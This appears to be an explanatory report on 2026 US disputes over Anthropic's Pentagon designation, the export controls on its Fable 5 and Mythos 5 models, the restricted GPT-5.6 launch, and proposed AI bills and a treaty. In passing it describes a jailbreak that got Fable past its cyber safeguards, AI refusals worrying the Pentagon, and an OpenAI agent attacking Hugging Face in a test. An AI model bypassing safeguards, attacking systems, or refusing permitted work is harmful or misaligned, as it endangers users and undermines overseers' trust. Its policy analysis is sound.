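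The majority thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable because Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what Claude would do. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Katsas's worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". This is a more serious danger than the secret sabotage that Lin dismissed, because a company that can train refusals into a model could train in more of them. But the known refusals are weak evidence of this danger, since they involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

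The majority also thought Hegseth did not have to choose a milder measure and could make a "clean break" without reviewing every system that used Claude. The judges doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had passed 900 billion dollars, according to The National Law Review. They excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, as war against Iran began within days of the break. Five weeks earlier, the same court had held that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese company Hesai respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

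The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because the laws use different words, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about motive. The free-speech findings are much harder to reconcile because they concern the same officials in the same week. Lin took the Pentagon's continued negotiations as a sign that it did not believe its own warnings, whereas the majority took them as a sign that it held no grudge over Anthropic's views. The majority could also point out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without reprisal.

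Lin's explanation accounts for more of what happened. A buyer who only wanted a contract term did not need to forbid other companies' unrelated dealings with the seller, or to announce the penalty in the language of a political quarrel. However, the D.C. Circuit was judging the narrower 2018 designation, which did not include the broadest of these measures.

### Henderson's dissent and the appeal

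Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, nominated by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She argued mainly that "or otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive, subversive manipulation, because the phrase follows sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list of specific acts as covering only acts of the same kind. In his Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier similarly complains that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

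Henderson also described what the ruling would mean for a contractor whose restrictions the Pentagon dislikes: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Lawyers who advise contractors have raised further cases. According to the National Law Review, a cloud company able to cut off customers who do not pay, or a developer able to push software updates, could now count as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the same question about a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's safety filters would seem to meet the definition too, so its position depends on the Pentagon continuing to accept them.

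Both rulings are in force. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

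Courts seldom grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer rates Anthropic's chances as better than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

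### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The government holds that elected officials, and the people they appoint, should decide how the country fights and whom it watches. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A supplier does not see the classified information behind an operation, and soldiers need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work. If every supplier attached its own conditions, company policies that no legislature had approved would limit national defence.

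The principle also protects people who agree with Anthropic, because another company could use the same freedom to withhold its model from a war that most citizens support, or to demand political favours. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology is dangerous even if it intends no sabotage. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company that could change the army's tools as it pleased would hold arbitrary power in Pettit's sense, however good its intentions.

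Anthropic's supporters point out that the executive branch usually decides for itself which surveillance is lawful, often in secret, and that people who do not know an agency is watching them cannot sue. The state has therefore always been restrained partly by people whose help it needs and who sometimes refuse. A supplier's refusal is a weak check, because Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, but it can still delay a programme and force officials to argue for it in public.

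If the government could punish companies for refusing its demands, others would agree beforehand, and the public would never hear of the demands. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, a loss few suppliers could bear. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any findings or hearing. The Clearinghouse also lists filings supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

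These principles conflict less than the parties suggested. Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and had offered to help it do so. If the Pentagon had ended the contract, it would have kept its authority over military decisions, and Anthropic would have kept its right to refuse. The government's best objection is that this would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. A ban on Claude in sensitive military systems could have dealt with that without the government claiming that the company endangered the nation. The majority reasoned, however, that Hegseth's concerns would have been just as damaging in an ordinary termination.

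By the standard of non-interference, Anthropic has suffered little so far, since it has grown rapidly and can still sell to the rest of the government. But the ruling exposes every military supplier to a power that the secretary can use whenever he reasonably fears that a product's limits will obstruct him, even if the supplier has acted in good faith. He must give reasons, which judges can review, but the D.C. Circuit's deference on national security leaves them little room to rule against him.

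Congress could settle most of the dispute by deciding whether agencies may buy Americans' data without a warrant and whether weapons may select and kill people without a human decision. If it prohibited both, a contract for "any lawful use" would include the limits Anthropic wanted, and officials would have to follow them no matter which company they bought from. If it permitted both, a company could still refuse to take part, but the government would have a much stronger claim that the public had decided. Congress has done neither, so the limits on these uses depend on what each company can negotiate.

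## The 2026 US order against two Anthropic models and government review before release

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, other officials were deciding what to do about AI models that can break into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and link them into a working attack without human help. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction in Fortune, Anthropic first gave it to 12 companies whose systems matter to American infrastructure, and then, after consulting security agencies, to about 40 more. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before criminals got similar tools.

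### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review of new models:

- The NSA's director would use a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
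- A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump called the framework voluntary and said that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. That disclaimer covers only the section itself, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies held under other laws. Officials who wanted to stop a release could still look for a statute that let them. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so if officials held a model for 60 days, its developer could not use the 30-day limit as grounds to sue.

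Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, although many people read them as a delay before public release. It also notes that Trump set no limit on how long those partners may have a model to themselves. The order does not define a trusted partner either. A developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public.

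### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards that block requests likely to help a cyberattack, and gave only Glasswing partners access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about another matter, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every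 company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At about 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government called to say Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

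The 90-minute deadline was therefore part of a demand made by telephone. The legal order came almost three hours after the deadline passed and took effect immediately.

Americans could legally have kept using both models. But American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule broadly covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own engineers, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, and any mistake could bring penalties.

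### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. He relied on two provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
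- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The law firm Mayer Brown found some public evidence for the first ground, given what the models could reportedly do in an attack. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide ban on every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies is an odd basis for a ban that also covers people such as Canadian accountants.

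The second ground, section 4817, requires departments to consult one another and notify the public before they single out a technology, according to two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no review between departments and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters. That may answer the question for section 744.22, but not obviously for section 4817, which has its own requirements.

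A deeper problem is that export controls govern things that move from one place or person to another, such as machines, files and know-how. Someone who uses Fable sends text and gets text back, while the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. BIS took this view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

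Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could reply that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, since a foreign laboratory can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations let a company in the United States give a foreign employee object code, the finished form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source. If sharing object code is not a deemed export despite that risk, the risk of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat as one.

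The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information that someone needs to build a controlled item. This theory fits the danger better, because it would cover instructions for a weapon but not recipes or essays. However, Lutnick named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify a controlled item that they would help to build. The theory would also give companies a reason to read what their foreign users ask.

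Members of Congress have proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Lawyers at Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, though a pending bill shows only what its sponsors believe. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

A court may never rule on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it can now argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. It avoided a ruling in the Bernstein case in a similar way. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the general law for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff must show that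 officials broke the statute or the Constitution and cannot win just by showing that they used poor judgment.

### Exemptions and restoration

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that organisations on an attached list, Annex A, could use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models in a letter seen by Reuters, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day. According to DW, the letter's conditions included a promise to look for security risks and fix them.

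Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But with the classifier, Fable more often refuses harmless programming requests and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing, significant computing power, and copies of its reports on attackers before publication.

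Those concessions all concern security, and Anthropic had offered some of this help before, but it made these promises while the government could still keep the company's best product off the market. The James Madison Institute's worry that such an office would extract concessions, starting with safety, describes this part of the episode well. The institute also feared that demands about speech would follow, but the terms made public so far don't support that.

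### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready in the same weeks and had been showing it to officials for about a month. On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the launch while the administration was still building its tests. The government had never before asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its release.

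OpenAI had thought it might have to release GPT-5.6 in steps, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected officials to approve every customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. Sam Altman told his staff that approval would go "customer by customer", in a memo quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, also phoned Altman. OpenAI complied, but described the limited launch as a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a general release.

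Officials sent OpenAI no public order and named no statute, so the company was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A review that companies join because they fear such limits works much like pre-release approval. China's registration of chatbots became a licence in a similar way, though American officials have asked about cyberattacks rather than political answers.

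The voluntary framework was due in early August. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies about it, but did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported discontent among developers outside that group. In October the policy analyst Adam Conner wrote in Lawfare that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release the document.

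Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A published benchmark would tell developers how to stay just under the threshold, and might show attackers which skills the NSA fears most. That is presumably why Trump ordered a classified test, but he did not order that the framework be classified too. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how long a review may take, who decides, how a company can object and whether the review covers open-weight models.

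### What it means for users

Lutnick addressed his letters to a company, but they restricted what individuals could use. On 11 June, a Brazilian nurse in Chicago and her American colleague could both ask Fable about a drug interaction. The letter required Anthropic to cut off the nurse because of her nationality. Her colleague could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, but both lost it, along with hundreds of millions of other people, according to Anthropic.

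A developer that expects a similar letter has good reason to collect passports or residence permits in advance, so that it can cut off foreigners and keep its American customers. This would reduce privacy, because everyone, including citizens, would have to prove their identity before using a chatbot. Anthropic had already started keeping Fable conversations for 30 days to detect misuse. A provider that held both identities and conversations would have records that other officials might want, and the Pentagon dispute revealed ways a government buyer or investigator can get them.

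The June exemptions shifted the test from nationality to employment. Foreign engineers could use Mythos 5 if their company was listed in Annex A, but not if they did the same work elsewhere. This may be defensible for a model as powerful as Mythos, because an organisation can vouch for its staff, control their accounts and answer for abuse. Anthropic had chosen Mythos users in much the same way before the government became involved. But an organisation that Anthropic turned down could still go to OpenAI. When officials control the list for every leading developer, an organisation they leave off has no comparable alternative.

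Such an organisation also has little basis for arguing its case, because the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, no application form and no duty to give reasons. In the executive order, Trump asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, which suggests that he did not want only large firms to benefit. But according to the Just Security article, lawyers at A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection, and a small hospital is unlikely to have anyone in Washington to do that.

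Measured against the four safeguards that American courts demand of licensing that affects speech, the June practice did poorly:

| Safeguard | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials published none, either for restricting the models or for restoring them |
| Prompt decision | Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks; officials cleared GPT-5.6 12 days after its limited launch |
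| Access to a judge | A customer sued, but the controls ended a week later |
| Burden of proof on the government | Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence, and had to show that its model was safe |

No court has settled whether using a hosted model counts as speech or reading, and whether courts would apply these safeguards depends on the answer. Users have an interest in the safeguards either way. The four House members asked Lutnick for much the same things. They requested the standards he had applied and the evidence, and asked what chance he had given Anthropic to fix the problem and who would decide when the model could return.

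### Recklessness or misunderstanding

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weakness had damaged the government's trust, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An angrier official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company knew someone could jailbreak Fable and released it anyway. A source close to the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first did nothing about the Amazon report. By this account, a quick fix or a pause would have avoided the whole affair.

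Part of the distrust dated from some weeks earlier. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos, and after officials approved it, the company told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Press reports named it as SK Telecom, which denied any basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic withdrew the company's access quickly when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

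This is the strongest part of the government's case, because export control has traditionally been concerned with dangerous tools in the hands of firms with possible links to rival states. Requiring a licence for Mythos accounts abroad would have been a targeted response. Lutnick's letter went much further by also covering users inside the United States and a public model with different safeguards.

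Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order. This charge is weaker because the framework did not exist when Anthropic released Fable, and Trump had called it voluntary. Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before the launch. Its representatives told Axios at one point that the government had not objected to the release and at another that it had explicitly approved it. Outsiders cannot verify either claim because the government had no formal way of giving approval.

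Anthropic maintains that the Amazon report contained nothing new. When its staff repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model they tried could also write the demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report and said the researchers had asked the questions that people defending their own systems normally ask. Neither piece of evidence is independent, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose Moussouris to read the report. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that the department assesses such risks at this centre. If Anthropic describes the centre's view correctly, the department's experts and its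 secretary reached very different conclusions.

The company had nevertheless given officials reason for alarm by saying repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public. Fable was a Mythos-class model with safeguards, so people who believed Anthropic's warnings could reasonably treat any hole in those safeguards as serious. Anthropic answers that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, and many security experts agree. A government that recalls a model after one narrow bypass would therefore have to recall every model.

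What it lacked was an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a grave one. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale based on four considerations:

1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it;
4. how easily others can find or obtain it.

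On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the scale's first criterion. Developers tend to be lenient when they grade flaws in their own products, so the scale would protect the public only if someone else did the scoring. But even a disputed score would give both sides something to argue about besides Anthropic's attitude. Axios reported that officials resented Anthropic's public dismissal of the report and its use of an outside expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with their thinking suggested that, since perfect safeguards may be impossible, an "attitude fix" might be enough. Philosophers of non-domination have long objected that people under arbitrary power learn to flatter those whose goodwill they depend on.

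Anthropic does not object to government power over releases, but it wants Congress to write the rules and officials to apply them equally to every frontier developer. Its rivals might suspect self-interest, since established companies can afford a review that would burden a newcomer. Just Security's article makes that argument about the whole industry. It describes a "Chokepoint State", in which a president governs by controlling access to something everyone needs, rewarding friends and punishing enemies without going through Congress. Large AI companies may like this arrangement, because they can influence one administration more easily than a statute, and the label of trusted partner helps keep competitors out.

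The article on the executive order assumes that everything depends on the industry's willing cooperation, but events showed that the government could also compel it. The rest of the theory fits events less neatly. Anthropic was as large and well connected as any AI company, yet it suffered most. OpenAI faced restrictions nine days after its chief executive sat beside Trump at a summit on 17 June. The theory better fits smaller developers who have not seen the framework.

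*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, starts from distrust of this president in particular. Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a left-leaning think tank that has opposed Trump throughout. The paper connects the letter with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and with an order against "woke AI", to argue that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. It also describes a scenario in which the White House names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. No evidence suggests that officials have done either, but the argument requires only that they could do so secretly, which is hard to deny because the framework is unpublished.

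### Emergency power

Conner still concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The first argument for it is that a model that can find flaws and chain them into attacks could do great damage in days, while a hearing or a new regulation takes months. If officials wait for proof of the danger, an attack may disable a hospital network first. Access to a hosted model can also be restored. Anthropic reopened Fable in less than three weeks, with its weights intact, whereas nobody could have undone a successful attack on a bank. Judge Warren reasoned the same way in the Progressive case.

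American law already allows officials to act first in some emergencies, for example by seizing diseased food. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, considers a real emergency unlikely but possible, even if the White House explained it badly. Officials may have known something they could not tell Anthropic over the telephone. The commentary also sensibly advises governments to prepare a good way to take down a model, because otherwise they will end up doing it badly.

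This defence is persuasive for the first day or two. It depends on the danger being specific to the models that officials stopped, but the public evidence suggests otherwise, since the weaker models that reproduced Amazon's results stayed online throughout. Stopping Fable also took a tool away from people who were using it to repair their own software, and Axios noted that allied countries lost cyber capabilities they had come to rely on. A shutdown can make an emergency worse if defenders lose a tool while attackers keep a comparable one.

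Lutnick also had milder options. He could have required a licence only for accounts in the countries that section 744.22 covers, or told Anthropic to block the disputed kind of request within a few days. Within about two weeks, Anthropic built a classifier that did roughly this. Officials say Anthropic had refused their request for a fix, which a source close to the company denies.

The government's conduct in the following weeks is harder to excuse. Once the models were offline, it had time to show its evidence to the company, to a judge behind closed doors, or to the four House members, who had asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting. In the diseased-food cases, the later hearing makes the earlier seizure lawful. Anthropic instead negotiated the models' return with the officials who had shut them down, and Lutnick kept the power to shut them down again.

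The restrictions also spread beyond the emergency. Officials limited GPT-5.6 because their tests were not ready, and Kessler presented the letter to Congress as a reason for other companies to cooperate. He may be right that this makes the country safer, and a developer that lets the NSA test a model for 30 days is probably doing the public a service. But a power that officials justify as temporary should expire unless someone renews it. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if he discloses the decision, the company can go to court and Congress can overrule him. Under a rule like that, Lutnick could still have acted on the Friday evening, but he would have had to give his reasons soon afterwards, and the users he cut off would have known whom to ask.

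## Bills and treaties to slow or cap AI

Several proposals before Congress would replace the improvised controls of June 2026 with a statute. They differ in what an official would have to show before stopping a model and in how many people the rules would cover. A draft treaty would go much further, halting work on the most powerful AI worldwide.

### Six proposals

Three of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on published safety plans, outside audits and emergency orders. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft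 from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out five principles for an AI law. He considers a general pause unworkable and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but thinks the industry must slow down enough to work safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his plan in detail.

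In November 2025, Scher and several colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs until the world could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. The draft measures training runs by their number of arithmetic operations, and chips by comparison with the H100, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2022.

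| Proposal | What triggers control | Who decides | Appeal | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Training above 10^26 operations; emergency orders need an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Fast hearing, then federal court | Developers, with duties that grow with their size |
| MONITOR | Release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator, using independent verifiers | Ordinary court review, unless Congress excludes it | Developers of advanced models |
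| SAFE AI | Failing government safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Sponsors promise due process | Frontier developers |
| Kill Switch | Training cost above $100 million, yearly revenue of at least $500 million from the system, and a dangerous incident | Homeland Security | Ordinary court review, unless Congress excludes it | Companies that offer such systems to others |
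| Amodei's plan | Tested abilities that outrun safety measures | A qualified agency | A defined administrative process | Frontier companies only |
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100-class chips, or training above 10^22 operations (declare) or 10^24 (banned) | An international technical body | Governments settle disputes; individuals have only their own courts | Anyone above the limits |

### Stopping a model or licensing it

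Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator blocks a release by not deciding. Under FRONTIER, the developer may release the model unless the secretary acts. MONITOR is safer if officials are careful and have enough staff. But under it, developers could wait indefinitely without receiving a refusal they could challenge, as Chinese chatbot companies can. Automatic approval after a deadline would remove much of the difference between MONITOR and FRONTIER.

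FRONTIER has the most detailed limits on emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. By contrast, under general administrative law the company usually has to show that an agency acted unreasonably, and judges defer to officials on national security.

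This power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could not have used his June letter for that purpose, though he might have argued that he was acting on a different ground, concern about foreign spies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted criminally without human oversight, or escaped control. Information that people can already find elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main defence of Fable, that rival models found the same software flaws, would therefore not have met this exception.

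Other parts leave more room for judgement. Licensed private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers have reduced a model's risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, because nobody can measure the benefits of an unreleased model. The July bill also contains no federal safety standard that a model must pass, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised version still lacks one.

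SAFE would regulate more of a company's internal work. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the government require developers to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Officials could in effect ban AI systems from doing AI research on their own. Companies would lose some freedom to run their own laboratories, but users would keep every model they already had. Supporters think control matters most here, because a model that designs its successor could advance too quickly for any review of finished products to keep up.

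The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that persuaded its sponsors to act, in which an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face. The act applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. This narrow wording protects companies from overreach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the agent was taking part in an internal test and used an unreleased model.

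Amodei's central proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addresses the same feedback loop as SAFE, with speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. According to Diario TI, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself. Amodei prefers thresholds based on tested ability to a cap on computing power, but proposes no specific values.

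A computing cap would be easier to apply fairly than a test of ability, because a developer can count operations before starting and a judge can check the sum. Tests measure the danger more directly, but someone must choose them, keep some of them secret, and decide what a score means. By the standard of non-domination, a crude rule that everyone can read may therefore leave people freer than an accurate one that depends on an official's judgement. A testing requirement would also bind companies only as far as the government's testing centre could keep up with releases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules.

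### Rules for companies instead of models

FRONTIER bases its requirements on training compute and developer size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must also publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. Verifiers assess only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

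In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies. They argued that a company's spending on AI research is a better indicator of the risk it poses than the size of one training run, and that the rules can cover its internal security and conduct as well as its products. A student who finds a cheap way to train a strong model would not be covered. This protects the student's freedom, but it is a weakness if strong models become cheap to train.

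Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that any AI company worth $1 billion or more need a charter approved by Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each charter would come up for renewal after ten years, and companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Her framework would limit private power more directly than the other proposals, but it does not define an AI company. Because Congress would vote on individual companies, legislators could easily reward friends and punish critics. A general law applied by a regulator would avoid some of that risk.

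### Enforcing a cap

Rules for a handful of companies need little surveillance because officials already know where the companies are, but a worldwide cap on AI training would need more.

1. **Registering large chip clusters.** President Biden's 2023 order on AI required owners to report clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the draft treaty, registration would start above 16 H100s, and owners would have to move larger clusters into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Fast connections between machines would make them count as one cluster, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading the chips across several buildings.
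2. **Tracking chips.** The few manufacturers of advanced chips could record every sale. A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a question, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The Chip Security Act, proposed in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* why lawmakers want stricter controls: Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A location check would not show what a chip is computing.
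3. **Reporting by cloud companies.** People can rent chips without owning any. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained certain large models. A cap would need similar reports on domestic customers, and a way to combine them, or someone could rent a small cluster from each of ten companies.
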